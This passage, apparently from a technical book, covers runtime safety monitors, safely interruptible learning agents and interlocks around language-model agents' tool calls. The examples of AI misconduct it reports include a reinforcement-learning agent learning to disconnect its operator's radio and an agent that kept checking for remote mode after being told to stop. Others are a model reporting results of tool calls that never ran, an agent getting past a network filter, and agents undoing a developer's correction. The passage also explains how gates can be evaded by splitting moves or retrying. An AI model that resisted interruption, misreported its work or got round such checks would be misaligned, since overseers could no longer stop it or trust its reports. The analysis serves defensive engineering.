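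They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 m/s. In the run they describe, the monitor repeatedly limited the speed and the rover finished without a collision. However, they had kept the side zones narrow to avoid needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide, partly on the grounds that the network could never command more than 1 m/s. The side protection therefore depended on a speed limit in the untrusted controller, which the attack removed, and a single run can't show that the zones were wide enough without that limit.

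### Verified fallbacks on a real robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a guarantee proved on a model can weaken on a machine. A delivery robot follows a path along a pavement and must stay within 1 metre of that path. It has two fallback controllers, both verified against a simple model of its motion. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The monitor predicts where the main controller's command will take the robot and allows the command only if at least one fallback could recover from there.

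The researchers created faults by reversing the main controller's steering. They tested the system first in the simple model, then in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally on the robot. They also varied how far ahead the monitor predicted.

| Largest deviation from the path | Predicting 0.05 s ahead | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 0.75 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model (4,000 runs) | 0.98 m | not tested | not tested | not tested |
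| Realistic simulation, circular path | 3.28 m | 1.22 m | 0.81 m | 0.47 m |
| Real robot, circular paths | 11.44 m | 2.31 m | 1.11 m | 0.68 m |

The guarantee held in every run of the model it was derived from. On the real robot, predicting the same 0.05 seconds ahead allowed a deviation of more than 11 metres. Predicting further ahead made the monitor switch earlier and left room for effects missing from the model, much as assuming a longer delay would for the cart. But the researchers found by trial that the monitor needed to predict 0.75 seconds ahead. They suggest adding wheel slip and slow actuators to the model so that the margin can be derived from the verification instead.

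The results at 0.5 seconds show a problem with the handoff itself. With either fallback alone, the real robot never strayed more than 0.94 metres. With both available, it passed the 1-metre limit on two of the three circular paths, in 3 of 35 interventions. The violations happened when control went directly to the faster fallback. Testing each fallback separately would not have revealed the fault.

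Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network, trained to imitate a human operator, drive the robot around an urban track. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of the path, with about one intervention per run, each lasting around a second. The monitor predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, although only predicting 0.75 seconds ahead had been enough in every earlier test on the robot. Three runs without injected faults are weak evidence of what would happen if the network failed badly.

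### Chattering, caution and the return of control

If a monitor switches in both directions at the same boundary, a system that hovers there can switch controllers many times a second. This is called chattering, and it wears out actuators. The usual fix is hysteresis, as in lane-keeping and in the pendulum's two thresholds of 1 and 0.1. Jäger and colleagues return control only in a small region around the path and allow a switch between fallbacks only towards a faster one, to limit the number of switches in each recovery.

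Blending the two controllers' commands would avoid abrupt switches, but opposing commands can cancel each other out. If the network steers left around a pillar and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands can send the vehicle straight into it.

The conditions for returning control depend on the machine's state, which doesn't show whether the controller is working again. After a push, the pendulum's network can safely resume because the network isn't faulty. If a network is failing because its camera is broken, the fallback will bring the machine to safety, the network will resume, and the same failure will follow. The rover's stop avoids this loop by requiring a person's acknowledgement, like the latch on a reactor trip. A designer could combine the two methods by allowing automatic return after the first intervention and requiring a person's acknowledgement after the third.

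Bumpless transfer causes little difficulty with these networks. The pendulum's network computes each command from the present state, averaged with its previous output, so it has no integral term to wind up while the fallback is active. A network with a longer memory could resume control with outdated information, and nobody would know which of its stored values to correct. Feeding it the real measurements and commands while the fallback is active might help, as it does for an observer, but there would be no equation to confirm that its memory was up to date.

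A monitor can also be too cautious. If the cart's designers don't know whether the floor will be wet, they might assume a deceleration of only 1 m/s². At 3 m/s, the monitor would then switch 4.8 metres from the wall, so the network could hardly ever use that speed in a corridor with a bend every 4 metres. Knowing more about the surroundings allows a smaller margin. Jäger and colleagues calculate separate recoverable sets for gentle and sharp bends, and the monitor uses only those that apply to the path ahead. This depends on estimating the bend correctly. Averaging over many points on the path can hide a sharp bend, while using only a few makes the monitor react to noise.

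Their second fallback also reduced caution slightly. In the simple model, the main controller could drift an average of 0.44 metres from the path before the monitor intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with one fallback.

### Letting the monitor use learned information

Some of the caution arises because the monitor lacks information that the network has. A car's safety layer might use a laser-based detector proven to detect any obstacle above a certain height at a given distance. If the detector can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, the car will brake for a box in the next lane.

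*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection, which certification standards normally forbid. The car still brakes fully for an obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane. The researchers made the network miss a stationary obstacle in each of 60 driving simulator tests, ten for each combination of system and obstacle position.

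| System | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Safety layer without lane information | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safety layer with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In these tests, lane information removed most of the needless stops, and no system hit the obstacle in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues also prove that this use of lane detection preserves the original guarantee, which covers failures of obstacle detection alone. The proof requires that lane detection neither feeds into the network's obstacle detection nor depends on it. If both fail at once, the guarantee no longer applies, and their formulas show what the added link can cost. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault causes a failure by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects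 it, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. The probability of failure is then

- f₁ without lane information in the safety layer
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with it.

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.5. Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk as marginal, which is true only if the two faults rarely coincide or the lane fault rarely misleads the safety layer. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But with the new link, a car that has misjudged its lane might place a box ahead in the next lane and only slow down, when it would otherwise have stopped.

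The definition of independence also allows failures with a common cause. Glare on a camera could impair lane and obstacle detection together, even if neither uses the other's output. The tests don't cover this case because they assume working sensors, correct lane detection and stationary obstacles.

The architecture has a second link, in the opposite direction, through which the safety layer can send the network's planner the constraint that a rejected command broke. The planner can then try again before the fallback brakes. The driving network in the main tests could not accept such constraints, so the researchers tested this link with a different planner in another simulator, and no test combined the two links. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough.

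### Failures outside the monitor's definition of safety

A monitor protects only against the failures its designers defined. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a budget. They injected faulty commands that could ruin the mission without causing a crash, such as a command to skip a checkpoint, and ran each type of monitor 108 times.

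| Monitor | Mission faults detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex monitor for collisions and vehicle safety | 0% | 44% |
| Monitor for mission rules, present state only | 41% | 44% |
| Monitor for vehicle safety and mission rules, with prediction | 59% | 73% |

The Simplex monitor worked as intended but had no information about checkpoints or budgets. The monitor that checked the mission's present state detected many faults but saved no additional missions, because it often intervened too late. A mission can have a point of no return, as the cart does, and a useful monitor has to act before it. Even the predictive monitor missed about four faults in ten. The planner in these tests followed fixed rules, so the injected faults may not resemble the mistakes of a learned planner.

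Checkpoints and budgets are still easy to state as rules. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use large language and vision models. The proposal is a research agenda. The models would help interpret scenes and suggest actions but would not control the machine directly. They would translate camera images into an explicit list of objects and relations, which ordinary software can check. The translation is the difficult part, because if the model leaves a pedestrian off the list, a monitor that relies on the list will approve a path through that pedestrian.

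### Learned advice above ordinary control loops

Building control has a more cautious arrangement, in which the verified controller always keeps control of the actuator. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four roles for reinforcement learning in heating and cooling systems: tuning the gains of a PID controller, replacing that controller, working together with a predictive controller, and choosing setpoints and schedules for the existing loops.

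The effect of overriding a learned controller depends on its role. If it has replaced the PID controller, an operator who switches it off must have another controller ready or work the valves by hand. If it only tunes the PID controller's gains, the PID controller can keep running with the last gains or return to an earlier set.

The existing control system stays most intact when the learned layer only chooses setpoints. In one scheme the review describes, a computer model of the building forecasts conditions and suggests new setpoints, and the building management system applies them through its standard control loops. If a loop is holding the supply air at 13°C and the learned layer suggests 15°C, an operator can reject the suggestion and the loop will keep holding 13°C. The building may use more energy, but it remains under control. If the learned layer crashes, the loop can keep its last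 setpoint.

The local loop is a weak defence against bad advice, because it will follow a harmful setpoint as accurately as a sensible one. The building system therefore needs its own limits on the setpoints it accepts. It has time to check each setpoint, because room temperature and air quality change slowly enough to leave several minutes between adjustments, whereas the pendulum's controller had 4 milliseconds.

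### Controllers that learn from being overridden

The networks on the pendulum, the rover and the delivery robot had finished learning before the tests, so they did not learn from the monitor's interventions. A controller that keeps learning raises another problem, because each override becomes part of its experience. Nesti and colleagues mention training a network on the physical machine as one benefit of their design. If each stop reduced such a network's reward, it might usefully learn to slow down near walls, but it might also learn to prevent the monitor from stopping it.

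Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed this problem in 2016. Their abstract, reproduced in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives the example of an agent that learns to disable its red stop button because interruptions reduce its reward. They wanted agents that would learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their formal definition, which has three parts. A rule determines when someone tries to interrupt the agent. An interruption policy supplies the actions that replace the agent's own. A probability θ, which rises towards 1 over time, determines how often an attempt takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if the behaviour it learns under these interruptions approaches the best behaviour for a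 world without them.

People want the agent to obey almost every interruption eventually, but if every interruption took effect from the start, the agent might never learn what happens when it carries on. The probability that an interruption takes effect therefore rises over time.

Whether an agent meets the definition depends on how it learns. Many agents keep an estimate Q of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, the agent moves the estimate for its last action towards a target made up of the immediate reward r and the estimated value of what comes next. Two common methods differ in the second part:

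- Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q of any action in the next state)
- Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action actually taken in the next state).

The factor γ, at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose a delivery cart earns 10 for bringing a parcel through a junction. Half the time, an operator at the junction makes it turn back, after which it earns only 2. The cart can also take a longer route worth 7, or first disconnect the operator's radio, which costs 1 and leaves 9. With γ = 1, the estimates settle at these values:

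| Plan | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the junction | 10 | 6 |
| Take the longer route | 7 | 7 |
| Disconnect the radio, then drive to the junction | 9 | 9 |

Sarsa averages over what happened at the junction, so its first estimate is half of 10 plus half of 2, and it learns to disconnect the radio. Q-learning uses the best action available at the junction, which is to carry on, no matter how often the operator imposed a different one. It therefore learns to drive to the junction with the radio connected.

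*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which describes small test environments for learning agents, gives the same explanation. Q-learning is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn about one way of behaving while following another. Sarsa and policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probability of each action, are "on-policy" and learn the value of what they do, including interruptions. A simple change can sometimes correct this. For example, Sarsa can calculate its updates with the action it would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

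### What the guarantee leaves out

The result for Q-learning requires enough exploration, because the cart must pass the junction often enough to learn that carrying on is worth 10. It describes the behaviour the agent approaches in the long run, so a cart that is still learning might avoid the junction for a while.

The form of the interruption matters more. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the solution relies on replacing the agent's action rather than holding the agent in place. Suppose the operator switches the cart off at the junction half the time, and the cart earns nothing when that happens. Q-learning counts those zeros as results of the cart's choice to carry on, so it records a value of 5 for that choice, the average of 10 and 0. Disconnecting the radio is worth 9, so Q-learning learns to do that instead. The guarantee therefore applies better to an operator who takes over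 the steering than to one who presses a stop button.

When several carts work together, overriding one changes the results that the others get from their own actions. Q-learning ignores an action imposed on the cart that is learning, but for a second cart whose deliveries depend on the first, the override is a change in the environment. The second cart could learn to keep the first away from the operator.

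Indifference to overrides has a drawback even when the guarantee holds. If the operator turns the cart back because of a chemical spill, the cart does not learn through Q-learning to avoid the junction. It will return on its next trip, and the operator will have to intervene again. Someone has to change the cart's reward or instructions to make the correction last.

The guarantee also concerns what an agent learns from experience, so it doesn't cover a planner that works out the consequences of an override in advance. If the planner knows that the operator turns carts back half the time, it can calculate before its first trip that driving to the junction is worth 6 and disconnecting the radio is worth 9. Orseau and Armstrong show that even idealised agents too powerful for any real computer to run can be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments, but a designer has to build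 the property in. A language-model agent with frozen weights could make the same calculation as the planner after reading one sentence about the operator in its context.

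## Tests on AI agents: stop switches and interlocks around tool calls

An agent that can predict an override may also find a way around it, so a stop switch or interlock should work even if the model does not comply with it. Developers can put a gate after the model, much as an electrician puts a selector switch after a pump's controller. The gate is ordinary code that checks each tool call before it runs and can block it.

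### One tool call at the gate

*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the Advanced Photon Source, a US laboratory that produces intense X-rays. Most of the agent's 61 tools are for analysing data, but it can also move the motors that position equipment. A wrong move can waste hours of beam time or damage the equipment. Before any command goes to a motor, code on the motor server checks the permitted range, the limit switches, the length of the move, the speed, and how long a continuous movement may last.

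Suppose a motor can travel from 0 to 100 millimetres and stands at 20. The model writes a request to move it to 999. A parser turns the text into the name of a tool and a number, and the gate compares the number with the motor's range and refuses. No command reaches the motor. The model receives an error message, which it can use in its next attempt. For an ordinary move, the rule is roughly

move allowed = target within range AND no limit switch active AND distance no more than half the range AND speed within bounds.

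A request for 80 is within range, but the gate rejects it because the 60-millimetre move is more than half the range. A request for 60 passes. The rule uses only the request and the motor's position and limits, so engineers can replace the model without changing the gate, just as they can retrain the network in a Simplex design without changing the monitor.

Tripathi and colleagues tested each of four models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 50 dangerous scenarios with a simulated motor controller.

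| Where the safety rules were | Unsafe commands in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| In a prompt of about 700 tokens (roughly 500 words) | 15 |
| In code that checked every motor command | 0 |

Nine of the 15 failures were single moves that were too long, and four were targets out of range. All four models failed at least once. The total comes from a single pass through the scenarios, so another pass might give a somewhat different number.

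The zero is a different kind of result because it comes from fixed code, which will refuse 999 every time if it refuses it once. The trials therefore mainly confirm that commands went through the checks and that the checks covered these scenarios. Refusal was the correct response in all 50 trials, so a gate that refused everything would have scored just as well. The test doesn't measure how many legitimate moves the gate blocks, or what happens when a real motor reports the wrong position.

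A gate that checks one call at a time also misses long movements split into shorter ones. It rejects the request for 80 but allows a move to 60 followed by a move to 80. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that each call can look harmless while the whole sequence is unsafe. To limit long movements, the gate would have to track recent ones, for example by adding up the distance travelled in the past minute.

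APEXA also checks what the agent reports. The software between the model and the tools sometimes dropped a call without any error, and the model then described results that didn't exist. For example, it reported file sizes and a comparison of two files that had never been created. If a response contains a tool call but no tool ran, the program now withholds the answer and makes the model try again. After repeated failures, the program reports that nothing was executed. This matters for stopping too, because an agent's statement that it has stopped a motor is not evidence that the motor has stopped.

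### Advice, configuration and direct execution

Not every model sends commands to an actuator. Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of boundary between a model's output and its effect, and stopping the model has a different result at each.

| What passes the boundary | Example | What remains after someone stops the model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | possible schedules, from which an optimiser chooses | the optimiser, working without suggestions |
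| Configuration | access rules for a group of devices | the rules, until someone replaces them |
| Direct execution | a request to restart a server | any call that has already started |

An agent's advice is the easiest output to override, because another component still makes the choice. The risk from configuration changes is easy to underestimate, because a faulty access rule that an agent wrote yesterday stays in force after the agent is switched off today. An interlock therefore has to check the rule before it takes effect, and an operator needs a way to restore the previous one.

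Wu and colleagues also separate checks by whether they can prevent, redirect or reverse an action. A second model that comments on a plan is part of an interlock only if ordinary code holds the call until the comment is favourable. An action that passes a check can become infeasible before it runs, so a gate should check the call when it is about to start, even if another component has already approved the plan.

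### An agent that writes recipes for a machine

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, let an agent run a real machine that makes X-ray mirrors by coating glass with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. The target was 30 pairs of layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The agent wrote a recipe and started it, and the machine's control software then carried it out over more than an hour, so the agent influenced the process mostly through configuration.

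The agent's software offered 17 tools in three tiers. Twelve only read the machine's state, four could check, upload, start or abort recipes, and one commanded devices directly. The agent's key covered only the first two tiers. The control software checks every call against the key and applies its interlocks on the same path that serves the operator's panels, so an interlock that blocks a button also blocks the equivalent call from the agent. A separate gate for the agent would have needed its own copy of the interlocks, and the two copies could have become inconsistent.

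The machine also has a selector for local or remote mode. In one session, the software rejected three uploads because the machine was in local mode. The agent's instructions were to stop in that situation, but it kept checking whether the machine was back in remote mode. If an operator had selected remote mode for some other reason, the agent could have uploaded its recipe at once, much as a pump left in Hand restarts when the power returns. A supervising model session ended the agent's session before that could happen.

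In another incident, the agent's process ended during the third run because its login credentials had expired, and the machine continued the recipe. This was convenient because the mirror was half finished, but it also meant that an operator could not have stopped the machine by closing the agent.

The first two complete mirrors missed the target thickness by about 20%. The agent corrected its recipe from the measurements, and the next two missed by 2.26% and 0.79%, within the 3% limit that the researchers had set in advance. The interlocks did not block any of the four runs, since a bad mirror does not endanger the machine. They also allowed a full run with no glass in the holder, because no sensor detects the glass.

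A mistake in the machine's configuration file was more worrying. It swapped the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves, so a recipe that was correct according to the file would have opened the wrong valve. An interlock that uses the same labels can't detect this. Penkov found the error while preparing the gas instructions, before the agent used the real machine.

Penkov and colleagues state that nobody deliberately tried to break their safety layer. They contrast it with a filter for trapped-ion experiments, whose developers ran 1,932 attack scripts and found that one stage could be evaded. The paper discloses that Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, and it lists 16 defects. The study is good evidence that an agent can work usefully behind a plant's existing interlocks, but it provides no evidence about an agent that looks for a way around them.

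### When the model runs out of attempts

A gate can list what is allowed instead of what is dangerous. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, do this with a finite-state machine, a table of the conditions a plant can be in and the permitted moves between them. For the reactor, the table might allow moves from "overheated" to "feed closed", then to "cooling" and then to "normal", but not directly from "overheated" to "normal".

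A model proposes a route from a fault to normal operation. A checking step looks up each move in a table of permitted moves and, if one is missing, returns the error so that the model can try again, up to five times. The researchers generated 20 random tables for each of ten sizes, from 4 to 25 conditions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found a permitted route every time. A small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest tables.

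These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The tables also didn't come from a real plant, and an ordinary search program would have solved all of them. The study still illustrates how much depends on the last attempt. The general design calls for a fallback controller or a person to take over when the attempts run out, but in this test the program selected the last route whether or not it was permitted. If it had been connected to a plant, the small Llama model would have supplied a forbidden route for 70% of the largest tables. An interlock has to refuse if no attempt is permitted, just as the reactor's feed valve stays shut without cooling water no matter how many times someone tries to open it.

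In a second experiment, models adjusted the power of two small heaters, with checks on the predicted temperature and the power. On the real heaters, each decision took 34 seconds on average, and the temperatures kept changing during that time. The model therefore received readings that conflicted with its predictions, which led to more rejected proposals and longer delays. A slow heater can tolerate these delays, but a faster process would need a separate controller to keep it safe while the model and the checks exchanged messages.

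### Dangers that no range describes

A position of 999 millimetres is out of range regardless of who requests it or why, but "send an email" has no such range. The address can be valid and the message short, but the harm still depends on what the message says and who reads it. Sending a price list to a colleague is harmless, but sending it to a competitor is damaging. Similarly, an edit that removes ten lines from a code repository might delete an unused function or the check on users' passwords. *What SCADA taught me about AI systems*, an undated personal note, identifies this as the limit of the comparison with industrial control, because plant software assumes a more explicit model of the process than language-model systems have.

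*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives two examples of commands that are valid and authorised but harmful. In one, an agent short of disk space deletes a folder called "active", which holds the only usable backups of a live database. In the other, an agent fixes a connection fault by opening a database to the whole internet. He and Yu argue that fixed rules ignore context and so miss such cases.

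The second example is weaker than they suggest, since a rule against public access to databases is easy to write and needs no context. Even the first can be partly covered by a measurable condition, such as "at least two complete backups from the past day must remain". Some dangers are missing from the list only because nobody has done the work a hazard analysis requires. The email is harder, because no count or range separates a good message from a bad one.

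For such cases, He and Yu propose a panel of models with different roles and from different makers. Ordinary code carries out a change only if enough of the models approve. In their own test on 500 scenarios, the panel reduced wrong approvals from 18.5% with a single reviewing model to 0.3%, and typically added 1.5 to 4 seconds. These figures exclude the ambiguous scenarios, where a judgement of meaning would be most useful.

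A panel also differs from a range check when an agent tries again. Suppose each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 0.3% chance of approval. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

A gate that relies on models may approve a request it previously refused, whereas the motor's range check returns the same result every time. The gate should therefore count refusals and, after a few, block further attempts until a person resets it.

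### Safe states and other paths

Stopping a motor is usually safe, and so is stopping an agent before it sends an email. But many digital jobs are unsafe to leave half done. Suppose an agent is changing a database password, first in the database and then in the website's settings. If someone stops it after the first change, the website can no longer log in to the database, which is worse than either keeping the old password or finishing the job.

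When a stop could fall between two linked changes, designers can make the changes take effect together, prepare a way to undo the first, or let the second finish before stopping. Someone has to choose among these options for each tool in advance. On Penkov's machine, a pause after a fault didn't close any valves or stop the gas, because the configuration didn't define a state for the machine to hold. Finishing the job isn't always safe either. Wu and colleagues report a system whose repair plans completed 71.9% of their tasks but restored the service in only 25% of cases.

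A gate, like a selector switch, must also be on every path to the actuator, and an agent that can edit files and run commands has two paths to the same file. Penkov and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their agent two sets of tools and no access to files, a command line or the web. General-purpose agents often need that access. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had got past a network filter during training, so the assumption of a single path can fail in practice.

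### Whether three layers are necessary

The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer of checks can make an agent safe. Its example is a care-home robot that a carer asks to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone who is resting.

Before the robot moves, software can check the plan against the request and the home's rules. Only current information about the building can show that Room 15 is closed for a medical procedure, and a control loop can detect a resident stepping into the corridor only during the journey. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that at least three layers are needed because these facts become available at different times. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

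The argument about time is convincing, because a gate that approves a journey at 9:00 can't check the corridor at 9:05. The run with the empty glass holder fits the argument, since the recipe was valid and the fault was in the machine's state. An additional layer would have helped only if it had a sensor for the glass.

It is less clear that the layers have to be separate, because one program could run a check at each of the three moments. Bensalem and colleagues reply that such a program would still contain the three stages, but then their result concerns only the number of stages. The argument for separating the layers is that they are then less likely to share a fault, which is also why a reactor's trip has its own thermometer. Bensalem and colleagues note that if one language model underlies several layers, a single failure can affect them all.

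Having three stages also suits robots better than office work. Once a mail server has accepted an email, the third stage has nothing left to correct. Copying a large database, however, takes long enough for checks along the way. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the probabilities their guarantees need, and that the design covers only one agent. In a pipeline, an instruction from another agent could pass the first layer without any check that a person had authorised it.

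### Stopping a pipeline

Suppose a pipeline is moving a shop's 10,000 customer records to a new database. When someone presses stop, one call is copying the records and has reached number 4,000. Two more steps are queued, the first to connect the website to the new database and the second to delete the old one. An earlier call to email customers about the move received no response, and a timer will send it again in 60 seconds.

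Stopping only the model may affect none of these. The copying runs on the database server, other software can take steps from the queue, and the timer doesn't need a model. To match the Off position, every call has to pass a gate that reads a switch:

call may start = switch in Auto AND call belongs to the current run AND all checks pass.

The switch must be outside the model's context, where a summary can't drop it and the agent can't edit it.

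The condition about the current run prevents an unwanted restart. Suppose this is run 7, and the operator turns the switch back to Auto after 50 seconds so another job can proceed. Without the condition, the timer would send the email ten seconds later and the queued steps could start, although nobody had decided to continue the move. If pressing stop also cancels run 7, the gate blocks any call with that number, and someone has to start run 8 deliberately. A reactor's trip separates reset from start for the same reason.

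| Part of the pipeline | If someone stops only the model | What it must do to match Off |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | may continue to record 10,000 | end in a state chosen in advance, which a separate reading confirms |
| Queued step: connect the website | may start when the copy ends | stay unexecuted, even after the switch returns to Auto |
| Queued step: delete the old database | may start next | stay unexecuted in the same way |
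| Retry timer | sends the email after 60 seconds | cancel, with the gate refusing any call it still makes |

The running copy is the hardest part because it has already passed the gate. Here the server can cancel it. The website still uses the old database, so 4,000 extra copies do no harm as long as someone deletes them or the next run allows for them. Stopping one step later could be more dangerous. If two of the shop's four web servers were already using the new database, orders would go to both databases, and the pipeline would have to finish or reverse the change before stopping.

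A person needs to check whether the email went out, because a lost reply doesn't mean that the call failed. After a lost connection, the software on Penkov's machine sensibly repeats only commands that read information, since a command that changes something may already have taken effect. Under that rule, the email would have had no retry timer.

A call might also start just as someone presses stop. The gate can handle this by reading the switch and recording the start of the call in one indivisible operation. Every call is then either refused or on a list of calls that were already running, so the operator knows what is left to stop. The display should read "stopping" until that list is empty and a check of the database confirms this. On Penkov's machine, the abort command returned immediately, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds, and an unanswered message box could delay it further.

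Turning the switch to Off does not isolate the pipeline from the database, just as it does not isolate a motor from its power supply. Before an engineer repairs the database by hand, an administrator should revoke the pipeline's database credentials. This also blocks any path around the gate that uses those credentials. The administrator may have to close existing connections too, because some databases check a password only when a connection begins.

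## Tests on AI agents: passing control and keeping corrections in force

A gate can stop an agent without relying on the model, but it can't make the agent continue sensibly after a person changes something. That requires the change to influence what the agent does next.

Suppose a pipeline is rewriting the checkout of an online shop. The coding agent has written a function that calculates a 20% tax on each item and rounds it to the nearest penny. The tax on a £1.99 item is 39.8p, which rounds to 40p, so the tax on three is £1.20. The shop's accountant wants the tax rounded once, on the total. Three items cost £5.97, and 20% of that is £1.194, which rounds to £1.19. The developer pauses the agents, edits the function and lets them resume.

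The coding agent can undo the edit in two ways. Its context still contains the old version of the file, so it may write that version back immediately. Or it may read the new version, run a test that the testing agent wrote earlier, get £1.19 where the test requires £1.20, and change the function back. The restart then looks smooth, but a few minutes later the tax is £1.20 again. The tank pump did much the same when it returned to automatic at exactly 60% and then drove the level back to 200 centimetres.

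### Terms for a transfer of control

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines the steps between the developer's pause and the agents' return. In TS 8200, the "controller" is the authorised person or other outside agent who controls the AI system, which in the example is the developer. Control engineers use the word differently.

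A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch or a function. A span of control is the set of control points that serve a particular purpose. The controller takes over a set of control points in an engagement and releases them in a disengagement. A transfer of control consists of both, and it changes only who can act. The developer who pauses the agents has therefore engaged the checkout file before editing it.

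These terms help locate mistakes. If the developer engages the file before the coding agent has let go of it, both can write to it at once. If the span covers only the coding agent, the testing agent can keep adding tests that expect £1.20 while the developer is editing. An engagement can include a confirmation that control has transferred, which would have helped the crew of the USS John S. McCain.

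ISO/IEC requires a controllable system to be able to represent its state to the controller, and to accept and execute instructions that change that state. A paused agent meets the first requirement only partly. The developer can read its context, but as ISO/IEC acknowledges, nobody can fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so some of its states may go unidentified. The specification classes uncertain states as unsafe, so even if every agent has stopped, the pipeline isn't in a safe state while nobody knows whether its last write to the file went through.

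The specification also covers the resources that control uses, such as time and energy, and its effects on the surroundings. Ideally, a transfer keeps these within reasonable limits and interrupts both sides as little as possible.

### Interruption and takeover

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption from takeover. An interruption pauses or stops the agent. In a takeover, the user directly controls the task environment, as in OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, or does particular steps of the agent's work. In Anthropic's agent teams, pressing the stop key is an interruption, and editing a file that an agent was working on is a takeover.

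In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, one user asked an agent to change a README file, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. The goal had not changed and the user had done none of the work, so the agent only had to start again.

Interruptions are harder for agents to handle when the goal also changes. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which a user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway. Even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions or gave answers that didn't fit the new goal. These users stated the change in words, but after a takeover the agent may have to work it out from the state of the files.

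Feng and colleagues point out that both controls depend on what happens to actions in progress, as with the half-finished password change. They also describe a feature of Operator that makes resuming harder. Operator normally takes regular screenshots of its work, but stops in "watch mode", when it is on a sensitive site such as a bank and requires the user's supervision. This protects private information, but if the user changes something during that time, the agent may resume with an old picture of the page. As a compromise, a product could give the agent only the final state of the page, once the user has approved it.

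Developers also have to decide what happens to the agent's unfinished reasoning when a user interrupts it. According to *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), some programs insert the user's message after the interrupted reasoning, while others discard the reasoning and restart. Control engineers make a similar choice when they decide whether to keep or reset a controller's integral term.

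### What takes the place of the integral

In a PI controller, the integral term carries past error into the next command. In the pipeline, text such as each agent's context, any summaries of earlier work, and the orchestrator's task list carries the past forward in the same way.

| Control loop | Pipeline | Can the developer read it? | Can the developer set it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command in force: pump at 60% | the function in the file | yes | yes, by editing the file |
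| Measurement: water level | test results | yes | no, they follow from the code and the tests |
| Setpoint: 200 cm | the request, and the £1.20 in the test | yes | yes, in every place where it appears |
| Integral | contexts, summaries and task list | yes, though it may be very long | the text, but not its exact effect |
| Tracking | giving agents the changed file before they act | yes, in a log | yes, as a rule in ordinary software |
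| Setpoint tracking | changing the request and the test to £1.19 | yes | yes, once someone decides that the edit should last |

For the tank, an engineer could solve one equation and set the integral to 50. A developer can open the coding agent's context and delete the old version of the function, but can't calculate what wording will make the agent's next edit agree with the file. The agent might also have mentioned rounding in its plan, a message to the testing agent and a comment on the task list. If any of these mentions remains, it can lead the agent to apply the old rule again.

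The immediate overwrite is the easier failure to prevent. Ordinary software can store a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes whenever the contents do, and apply the rule

write allowed = file unchanged since this agent last read it.

After the pause, the coding agent's write fails because the file's fingerprint has changed, so the agent has to read the new version before it can write. The rule works even if the agent doesn't know that anyone took over. It is roughly equivalent to tracking, and like tracking, it only ensures that the agent starts from the current state. Once the agent has read the file, the rule allows it to restore the item-by-item rounding.

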